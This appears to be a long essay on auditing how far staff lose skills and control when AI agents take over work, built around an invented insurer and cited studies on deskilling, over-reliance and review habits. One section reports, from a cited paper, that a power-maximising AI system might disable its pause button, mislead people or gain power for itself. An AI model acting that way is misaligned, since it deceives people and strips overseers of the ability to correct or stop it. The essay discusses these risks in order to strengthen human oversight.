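People's limited ability to choose well enters through C, which depends on what a person would actually do and not on the best possible action. The 2025 paper assumes that people sometimes follow habits and otherwise tend towards better actions without always finding the best one. A parameter β describes how reliably they find it. If a menu has k options, each leading to a different goal, the chance of choosing the intended one is

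$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

With β = 2, this is 88% for two options, 60% for six and 28% for twenty. The sums are then about 1.55, 2.13 and 1.57, so a person has hardly more power with twenty options than with two. By this measure, the insurer could reduce an employee's power by having the agents present every conceivable settlement.

The 2026 paper also combines the power of different people in a way that protects those with the least. Its formula is

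$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where Iₕ is the power of person h and ξ sets how strongly the result penalises inequality. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, enough for one reliable choice between two goals. If one of them loses that choice, P falls however much power the other gains. An average would hide this loss. It could rise when managers gain new options from the agents while claimants lose their last alternative.

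The experimental evidence is limited. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from a target square. The robot did not know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to help without knowing what a person wants, but not that anyone could calculate the metric for a real organisation, where nobody can list every state and goal.

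### Four tasks with and without the agents

An auditor can use a much simpler version. It replaces the full set of goals with a short list of tasks and adds up the probabilities of success without squaring them. Suppose the insurer's staff choose four tasks that matter to them, and tests give these invented probabilities:

| Task | With agents | Without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a spoiled-food claim within a day | 0.9 | 0.6 |
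| Settle a burst-pipe claim within a week | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Answer a claimant's question within an hour | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Find every claim affected by a known error within a day | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.4 | 1.2 |

If staff attempted each of the four tasks separately, they would succeed at an average of 3.4 with the agents and 1.2 without them. Their dependence is the difference of 2.2 tasks, or 65% of what they can do now. If each task's probability of success is squared before adding, as Heitzig and Potham recommend, the sums are 2.90 and 0.62, and the loss is 79%.

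A year later, the sums are 3.7 with the agents and 0.7 without them, so staff can do more than before with the agents and less without them. An auditor who tested staff only with the agents would report progress. But a manager who wants to threaten the supplier with doing without agents is now in a weaker position, because carrying out the threat would mean losing 3.0 tasks, up from 2.2.

These sums don't show how dependence arose. Suppose staff could manage 2.0 of the four tasks before the insurer introduced the agents. Of the 2.2-task difference in the first year of measurement, 1.4 would then be what the agents add to staff's original ability, and 0.8 would be ability staff have since lost. Removing the agents would not return the insurer to its old position. In the call centre, staff's ability to work without help improved instead, at least in speed.

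The choice of tasks can change the measured loss. If the auditor split the task of answering questions into telephone, email and chat, each with the same probabilities, the sums would become 5.0 and 1.4, and the loss would rise from 65% to 72%. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the same problem in their metric, where a goal counts for more if it comes in many variations. The auditor should therefore settle the list before testing and keep it the same each year. Claimants need their own list, because what staff can do matters to them only if it gets their claims paid.

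### If an AI system maximised human power

A metric that is useful for auditing an AI system may be dangerous as the system's goal. Heitzig and Potham expect a system that aims to increase human power to have many good incentives, such as an incentive to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. But they warn that it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped people reach more goals. It might also inadvertently gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. And it could act on wishful thinking if its model of the world were wrong in a convenient way.

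Dependence is a problem because pausing the system takes away the power that people get from it. In one example in the 2026 paper, a person has 100 bits of power in other matters while the system runs and 90 while it is paused. The system leaves its pause button working only if it predicts that the person will press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. The paper's approximation implies that widening the gap from 10 bits to 20 would roughly halve this threshold. The more people depended on such a system, the stronger its incentive would be to stop them from pausing it. It would usually disable a button that permanently destroyed it.

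Heitzig and Potham propose maximising the metric only softly, so that the system favours actions with higher scores without always taking the highest. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large environments with many agents.

To discourage dependence, they suggest making the system assume that it may stop working at some point. The four-task example shows how much depends on the assumed risk. If q is the chance that the agents are unavailable, the average number of tasks that staff can do is

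$$(1-q)\,A + q\,B$$

where A is the sum with agents and B the sum without them. With q at 5%, the score still rises over the year, from 3.29 to 3.55. It falls only if q is above 37.5%. A designer who relied on a small assumed risk of failure would therefore still reward the change that left staff less able to work alone. A separate minimum for B would prevent this, for example a rule that staff must always be able to manage at least 1.2 of the four tasks without the agents.

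## Testing skills and judgement without the agents

A withdrawal drill can show that staff fall below the minimum the insurer has set for work without the agents, but it doesn't show why. An employee who cannot settle a burst-pipe claim alone may have lost the skill or may never have learned it. An employee who approves a wrong refusal may be unable to recognise the error, or may be able to but trust the agents instead. These problems have different remedies, so the auditor has to test for them separately. The examples in the table are invented:

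| What happens | Example at the insurer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People use the agents | An employee opens the agents' summary for every claim | Usage logs |
| People rely on the agents when they are wrong | An employee who can recognise a burst pipe accepts a finding of slow seepage | Planted errors, with and without the agents' recommendation |
| Experienced people lose a skill | A senior handler can no longer tell the two apart from photographs | Repeated unaided tests of the same people |
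| Newcomers never acquire a skill | A trainee has never assessed a photograph without seeing the agents' finding first | Comparison of newcomers trained with and without agents |

Usage logs are the cheapest of these to collect but the least informative for the auditor. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles independently improved more. How often people asked for help did not predict their improvement, once the analysis accounted for their initial ability and independent effort. The insurer would therefore learn more from recording whether staff look at the original documents first than from counting how often they open a summary.

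### Relying on agents that are wrong

The seeded test measures what share of planted errors staff catch, but not whether the agents misled them. Someone who misses an error might have decided the claim wrongly even without a recommendation. To find out, the auditor can write a set of difficult fictional claims and randomly vary what staff see. Staff always get the original documents. They also get a correct recommendation for a third of the claims, a wrong one for another third, and no recommendation for the rest.

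Suppose staff decide 70% of the claims correctly without a recommendation, 95% with a correct one and 30% with a wrong one (all invented figures). A wrong recommendation then lowers their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If they had decided only 35% correctly without a recommendation, a wrong one would lower their accuracy by just 5 points. The agents would barely be misleading them, and they would need training in claims more than warnings about AI.

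Relying on the agents can still be reasonable. If a₀ is the share of correct decisions without a recommendation, a₁ the share with a correct one and a₂ the share with a wrong one, staff decide more claims correctly with the agents as long as the agents' error rate is below

$$b^* = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a_1 - a_2} = \frac{0.95 - 0.70}{0.95 - 0.30} \approx 38\%$$

If the agents are wrong on 5% of these claims, staff would get about 92% right with the agents and 70% without them. Telling staff to trust the agents less could make the average decision worse. But the average is a poor measure of people's ability to correct the agents, which depends on the 30%.

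### Whether experienced people lose skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they used the tool only on some days, and on the days without it they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

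The result is troubling because the doctors were experienced, but the study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The patients differed somewhat. The fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

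Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres with higher initial rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates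 were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the tool differed significantly from its rate before.

The trial could have missed a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The tool also made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years after the tool's introduction, but doctors may improve with practice over that long, which could hide a loss.

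The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors may have become used to help without losing the underlying skill. Their patients would still have been worse off on the days without AI.

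The insurer can look for both effects with repeated tests:

1. Specialists write several sets of fictional claims and check on other handlers that the sets are equally difficult.
2. Each employee decides one set alone before the insurer introduces the agents, or as soon as possible afterwards.
3. Every six months, each employee decides a new set on an ordinary working day, early in the shift, because reviewers' detection can fall during a long session.
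4. Employees who score lower than before spend two weeks handling claims by hand, then take another set.
5. A comparison group, perhaps at a branch that still works by hand, takes the same tests.

A quick recovery in the fourth step suggests that people were out of practice or used to having help. If the score stays low, they have probably lost some of the underlying ability. Some people with low scores will have had a bad day and would do better on any retest, so the auditor should also retest a few of them without the two weeks of practice.

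A small team needs a long test to distinguish a decline in skill from chance. Suppose the 8 employees each decide 20 claims and get 136 of 160 right (85%), then 124 of 160 (78%) a year later. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 1, so the decline could be chance. With 40 claims each and the same rates, the interval would run from a fall of 13.5 points to a fall of 1.5. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because one person's answers resemble one another.

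### Whether newcomers acquire skills

A trainee's unaided score will usually rise with experience, even if the agents slow their learning. Testing the same trainee repeatedly therefore can't show what they failed to learn because of the agents. To find that out, the auditor needs to compare trainees who used agents with a similar group who trained without them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an early large experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students later did worse without it. A version that worked as a tutor and guided students through the problem partly reduced the harm. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the comparison between the two versions still suggests that the kind of help matters. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025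 study by Barcaui, in which undergraduates showed lasting losses after coursework with AI.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on adults with a newer model, GPT-5. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that could supply the answers, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the other group. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with the assistant could pass by copying answers, so the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it.

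A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, corrected this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71% of problems solved in the AI group and 77% in the other. People in the AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but the difference was not significant in the second. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two kinds of user had started at a similar level, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the study shows a short-term effect. Pay did not depend on the answers, and the assistant disappeared without warning, so some of the effect may be annoyance at losing it.

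Professional work gives similar results. In a trial at Anthropic (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar software library by completing two tasks. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The paper reports this as 17%, but it is closer to 15% of the total. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster overall.

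The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned the library by solving those errors. If that also holds for claims, agents that hand trainees clean files would deprive them of practice at finding and explaining errors, which supervisors must do.

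The programmers used the assistant in different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
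| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. It does show that an auditor can infer little from the finished work, because the two people who scored 86% had let the assistant write their code, much like the four who scored 39%.

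The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show what people would have known months later. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents that do the whole task, but they expect these to do more harm, because even composing a question to a chat assistant takes some thought.

They also had trouble stopping the comparison group from using AI. In a first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Trainees who take an insurer's unaided test at home may also use a chatbot, so their scores may not reflect their own skill.

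AI use can also be associated with better skills, as it was for the call-centre workers who stayed faster during outages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users. But for recent entrants who reached the ICPC, an international contest for university teams, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI.

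The paper's explanation is that the contest admits people who use AI to practise more effectively and filters out those who let it replace practice. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody observed the AI use directly and people who reach the ICPC are unusual in many ways. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same work with AI, so an employer may need to evaluate them without it to tell them apart.

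The insurer could randomly assign new trainees to spend their first three months with or without agents, then test everyone without agents after a year. It would need about 30 trainees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the programming trial, and about 115 in each group for an effect half that size. An insurer with a staff of 8 can't do this alone, but several insurers could pool their trainees. A third group could use agents that ask trainees for their own assessment before showing a recommendation, since how people use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

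### Judgement and user satisfaction

A claims decision also involves values. When the evidence is ambiguous, an employee may have to decide how much a family's hardship should count. Such cases have no answer key, so a test of employees working without the agents can't be scored just by counting correct answers.

*Who's in Charge?* provides a vocabulary for what can go wrong. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for three forms of "disempowerment potential":

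- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a groundless suspicion of being watched.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that someone hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential means that someone leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as it wrote it.

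Severe cases of each form occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. When the study also counted moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three forms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Insurance claims are probably closer to software development than to relationships, but decisions about hardship or suspected fraud involve judgements about people.

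These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. For example, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that people had acted against their own values, often by sending a message they later regretted. This is probably an underestimate, since many people would never return to the conversation to say so. A Claude model also rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

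The study looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. However, the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. The study doesn't attribute the rise to any particular model.

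Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with any of the three forms of disempowerment potential. Approval was above average even where people showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only where people showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values.

User satisfaction therefore can't be used to measure influence. It can rise as people give up more of their judgement, and it tends to fall only after they notice that something has gone wrong. People who have accepted a false belief have no reason to complain about it. An insurer that selected its AI agents by how highly staff rated them might end up with the agents that agree with staff most readily, or that let them think the least. Satisfaction surveys are still useful for finding out if the software is slow or confusing.

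More specific questions may work better. In the programming trial, both groups enjoyed the task, but those without AI reported learning more, which matched their quiz results. Even so, testing people is safer than asking how much they think they have learned.

To test judgement at the insurer, the auditor can ask staff to write down what should matter in ambiguous claims, then have them decide some claims with the agents' recommendation and others without it. Suppose their decisions match their stated priorities in 80% of claims without a recommendation and 55% with one. The agents may have led them away from their values, or may have raised a consideration that changed their minds. A few weeks later, the auditor can show staff both decisions they could have made on each claim, without saying which one they chose, and ask which they would defend. If they mostly pick the one that matches their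 original priorities, it is more likely that the agents led them away from their values.

### Which skills to test

People have always given up skills when better tools arrived, and testing everything that staff used to do would waste their time. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want.

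This argument is right about many skills, but it concerns a person in a given situation, whereas an organisation must also cope when the situation changes. If satellite navigation fails at sea, the old skill suddenly matters. It matters too if everyone who could teach it has retired. An auditor can therefore use a broader rule, and test a skill if people need it to notice errors, judge by their own values, take over from the agents or train successors. Applied to the invented insurer, the rule gives the following list:

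| Skill | Why people need it | Test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a burst pipe from slow seepage in photographs | To notice errors | Yes |
| Weighing hardship when the evidence is ambiguous | To judge by their own values | Yes |
| Settling an urgent claim and booking a builder by hand | To take over | Yes |
| Explaining to a trainee why a claim is suspicious | To train successors | Yes |
| Adding up a long list of damaged items without a calculator | For none of these | No |
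| Typing up a standard letter from memory | For none of these | No |

Not everyone needs every skill on the list. Anyone who approves claims has to be able to notice errors, but the insurer may need only a few people who can train others. If each trainer independently has a 20% chance of being absent or having left when needed, the chance that no trainer is available is 4% with two trainers and 0.8% with three. The chance is higher if a single event, such as a round of redundancies, could remove them all.

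The list can also change. It would include adding up damaged items by hand if the calculator and the agents ran on the same system and could fail together. The auditor should therefore review the list whenever the insurer gives the agents new work.

### From one assistant to many agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns one person using one tool. The insurer's 8 employees oversee 40 agents and mostly see finished files. They have less chance to practise than programmers with a chat assistant, so the findings on learning may understate the risk for them. But supervising agents is a skill too, and people may become better at it while forgetting how to do the underlying work.

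Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some evidence of what that skill consists of. A model rated each user's expertise in the task on five levels, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a financial script had to follow. Sessions with novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

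Expertise mattered especially when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. By contrast, in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other jobs (34% and 29%).

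This suggests that the insurer should prioritize preserving knowledge of claims over knowledge of AI. It fits the earlier finding that programming skill, not experience with agents, helped people fix hidden errors. Most of the benefit came with a working grasp of the subject, so staff may not all need to be specialists.

The evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the reverse. Users who recovered from trouble may therefore have been rated as experts partly because they recovered. The study also doesn't show whether anyone's expertise grew or declined. An expert's instruction led to 12 agent actions on average, compared with 5 for a novice's. Experts can evidently direct more work at once, but they also do less of it themselves, which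 could eventually erode the knowledge that makes them good at directing it.

The study also does not test whether someone who can direct one agent can supervise 40. At the insurer, a mistake may have occurred three steps earlier, in a record the employee never opens. The auditor can test knowledge of claims separately from the ability to supervise a group of agents by giving the same staff three tasks, with similar fictional claims in random order. In the first, they assess claims from the original documents. In the second, they check one agent's assessment of a claim. In the third, they check a file that has passed through the whole chain and say where any error arose.

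Suppose staff recognise a burst pipe in 85% of cases from the documents alone, in 60% when one agent has called it seepage, and in 30% when the whole chain has repeated the error. They know how to assess a burst pipe, so more claims training would probably not help much. The insurer should first change what they see, for example by putting the photograph next to the intake agent's description. If staff recognised only 35% from the documents alone, a better screen would not be enough, and the insurer would have to give them regular practice at assessing claims themselves.

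## Reading the indicators over time and reaching a verdict

A staff that catches 30% of planted errors could be getting better or worse, and a single test cannot show which. The auditor has to repeat the tests. Suppose the invented insurer does so every quarter for two years, with these invented results:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims seen by staff | 20% | 19% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 12% |
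| Planted errors caught | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% | 20% | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| Wrong claims stopped by veto | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Wrong refusals corrected on appeal | 18% | 19% | 18% | 17% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Claims staff could settle alone | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Claims the agents get wrong | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

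The veto figures assume that 60% of staff's orders arrive in time throughout the period, and that the agents obey every order that does. People now stop one wrong claim in 100, down from one in 28. But the agents also make fewer mistakes, about 300 a month instead of 500.

### Making the quarters comparable

The definitions have to stay the same from quarter to quarter. If "seen by staff" means reading the whole file in one quarter and opening the summary in the next, the share can rise while staff read less. When a definition has to change, the auditor should calculate the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least one quarter.

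The planted errors also have to be equally difficult from one test to the next. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden error in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. At those rates, people would fix about 42% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of both, and about 25% in a test with three hard cases for every easy one, even if nobody's skill had changed.

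Staff would remember files they had seen before, so the auditor can't reuse them. Instead, specialists can write all 800 cases at the start and assign them to the eight quarters at random. The cases will become outdated as the agents' mistakes change, so the auditor should add a set of cases with newer errors and report those results separately.

Feedback and timing also affect how many errors people fix. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% before to 51% after. Practice may explain part of the rise, but staff who have just seen their scores are not comparable with staff who haven't. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to give feedback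 on a fixed schedule and avoid planting errors just after the agents have visibly failed.

The auditor should follow the same people over time to see how individuals change, because a team's average can also change when staff are replaced. Suppose two of the 8 employees each catch 50% of errors and leave, and their replacements each catch 10%. The team's average falls from 30% to 20% although no individual has got worse. The auditor also needs the average for everyone on duty, because it shows how well claimants are protected.

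A panel also makes self-ratings more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than they usually did, but people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time than others. So an employee's rating is worth comparing with their own earlier ratings, but not with a colleague's.

Finally, the baseline must stay fixed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and measures loss against what that person could originally have achieved alone, judged by their original goals. An insurer that compared each quarter only with the previous one would see seven small declines in staff capacity rather than the total loss of 35 points.

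### Experience, users and product

An indicator can change because people gain experience, because different people or cases enter the data, or because the product changes. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code grew for months, then shortened somewhat from mid-January 2026. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Anthropic says it can measure only the net result of such changes.

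To isolate the effect of experience, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval, while the date added little. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

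Reviewers' comments also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably approving by habit under a growing workload. However, they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. A seeded test could distinguish habit from better code.

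Changes in who or what is in the data can look like changes in behaviour. Between the April and September 2026 releases of the coding sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of the agents' code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, or people on the new projects may have used them differently.

The same could be true of the insurer's fall from 20% to 12% of claims seen. Suppose staff always see 10% of small claims and 60% of large ones. If small claims grow from 80% to 96% of the total, the overall share drops from 20% to 12%, although a claim of either size is as likely to reach a person as before. To remove this effect, the auditor can hold the mix of claims constant:

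$$R_t = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,t}$$

where wₖ is the share of claims of type k in the first quarter and rₖ,ₜ is the share of that type that staff see in quarter t. If only the mix changed, R stays at 20%. If the mix stayed the same but staff now see just 6% of small claims and 36% of large ones, R falls to 12%. Adjustments of this kind matter for coding agents too. In seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic.

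The effect of a product change is easiest to isolate by running the old and new versions at the same time. *Wink* (2026) reports a live test of a system that helps coding agents recover from misbehaviour. Engineers whose agents had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than those whose agents didn't. Because both groups worked over the same period, growing experience or trust can't easily explain the difference. The insurer could likewise send a random tenth of claims through the old version for three months after each update.

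Evaluators can also track changes in the software without observing users. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, scores an agent by inspecting the code that coordinates its actions, including the oversight built into that code. Repeating the inspection after each update would let evaluators see whether the update had reduced people's role, before anyone's habits had time to change.

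### When an automated check replaces human approval

When a system switches from human approval to an automated check, as with Anthropic's change of default in August 2026, an indicator's values before and after the switch can't be compared directly. Suppose the insurer's staff used to decide on 1,000 proposals and reject 30. The insurer then installs a check that refers only 50 of the 1,000 to staff, who reject 20. The staff's rejection rate rises from 3% to 40%, even though the number of proposals they reject falls from 30 to 20. A chart that joined the two rates would suggest that staff had suddenly become more vigilant.

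The people in the data change as well. Anthropic did not change the setting for users who had already chosen a default, so those who still approve actions by hand are disproportionately people who chose to. The old series was probably drifting before the switch. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its automated review interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. That figure reflects how the review system works at least as much as how users behave.

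The auditor should therefore end the old series at the switch and start a new one. To connect the two, the insurer can process a random tenth of claims the old way for one quarter. The auditor should also plant errors before the check and record whether the check, a person or nobody stopped each one. Suppose the check stops 60 of 100 planted errors and refers another 10 to staff, who catch 3. The insurer then stops 63% of the planted errors, but people stop only 3%.

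### Telling a decline from noise

With 100 planted errors a quarter, the 16-point fall from 30% to 14% (95% interval about 5 to 27) is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The fall from 30% to 25% in the second quarter could easily be noise, since its interval runs from a drop of 17 points to a rise of 7. The insurer would need about 1,250 planted errors in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 5 points. Staff see 6,000 real claims in the first quarter, so roughly one file in six would be fake, and staff would soon learn to look for the fakes.

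Small declines are easier to detect if the auditor adds them up. One common method, the cumulative sum, counts how far each result falls short of a reference level slightly below the starting rate:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 28 - x_t)$$

Here xₜ is the percentage of errors caught in quarter t. The sum starts at zero, and results above 28% reduce it, though never below zero. For the insurer, the sum over six quarters is 0, 3, 4, 9, 17 and 26, so an alarm set at 20 goes off in the sixth. If the true rate stayed at 30%, this rule would give a false alarm about once in 300 quarters. But if the true rate had been 25% from the start, and the first result was lucky, the alarm would probably go off within about two years without any decline. The first test should therefore be larger than the later ones.

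If the auditor compared every quarter with the first at the 5% level and stopped at the first significant difference, the overall chance of a false alarm would exceed 5%, because each comparison is another chance to be wrong. The auditor should choose the rule for declaring a change before seeing the data. For appeals, the first estimate of 18% had an interval from 15% to 24%, so the later figure of 17% is no evidence of a change.

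### Setting an alarm by recovery time

An alarm that waits for statistical certainty may come too late to be useful. For staff capacity, the alarm level should depend on how long recovery takes:

$$A = M + sL$$

where M is the lowest acceptable level, s is the fall per quarter and L is the number of quarters that recovery takes. Suppose urgent claims make up 20% of the total, so staff must always be able to settle at least that many. Capacity falls 5 points a quarter, retraining takes three quarters, and the decline continues until retraining is complete. The insurer then has to act when capacity reaches 20 + 5 × 3 = 35%, which happens in the sixth quarter.

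By the eighth quarter, capacity is 25%, still above the minimum, so a manager who looked only at the minimum might not notice that if retraining started then, capacity would drop to 10% before the retraining took effect. If managers also need a quarter to approve the budget, the alarm level rises to 40% and action is due in the fifth quarter. Retraining may also take longer as experienced staff leave, since fewer people are left to teach. If recovery takes five quarters, the insurer would have to act at 45%, in the fourth quarter.

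The insurer should measure its own rate of decline, because published rates are a poor substitute. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long institutions have before their loss of capacity becomes irreversible. It assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year and that disuse causes a further 9% of atrophy. These assumptions are based on earlier research about organisations and skills, which covers a very wide range. One of the studies cited for the 8% reports skill losses of 10–15% a month. An institution would lose half of its capacity in about eight years at 8% a year, but in less than seven months at 10% a month.

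### Rehearsing a human takeover

Low influence can be reversible. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. An insurer whose staff can settle only 25% of claims today, but could settle 60% after three quarters of retraining, has a serious but fixable problem.

A withdrawal drill measures what people can do this week. A takeover rehearsal lasts longer and tests whether they can rebuild what they have lost:

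1. The person who would have the authority in a real emergency orders staff to take over one type of claim, such as burst pipes.
2. Staff obtain the files, passwords and repair bookings they need without help from the agents or their supplier.
3. They decide these claims for a full quarter, with whatever retraining and hiring the emergency plan provides. The agents step in only if a claimant would otherwise miss a deadline.
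4. Each week, the auditor records the share that staff settle correctly and on time.
5. At the end, managers change the agents' instructions and hand back only the work they choose to. Replayed claims show whether the changes took effect.

Suppose staff settle 25% of burst-pipe claims in the first week, 38% in the fifth, 50% in the ninth and 52% in the thirteenth. They are still improving, but more slowly, and the insurer may need new people to get back to 60%. The rehearsal also lets the insurer measure the recovery time used in the alarm formula instead of guessing it.

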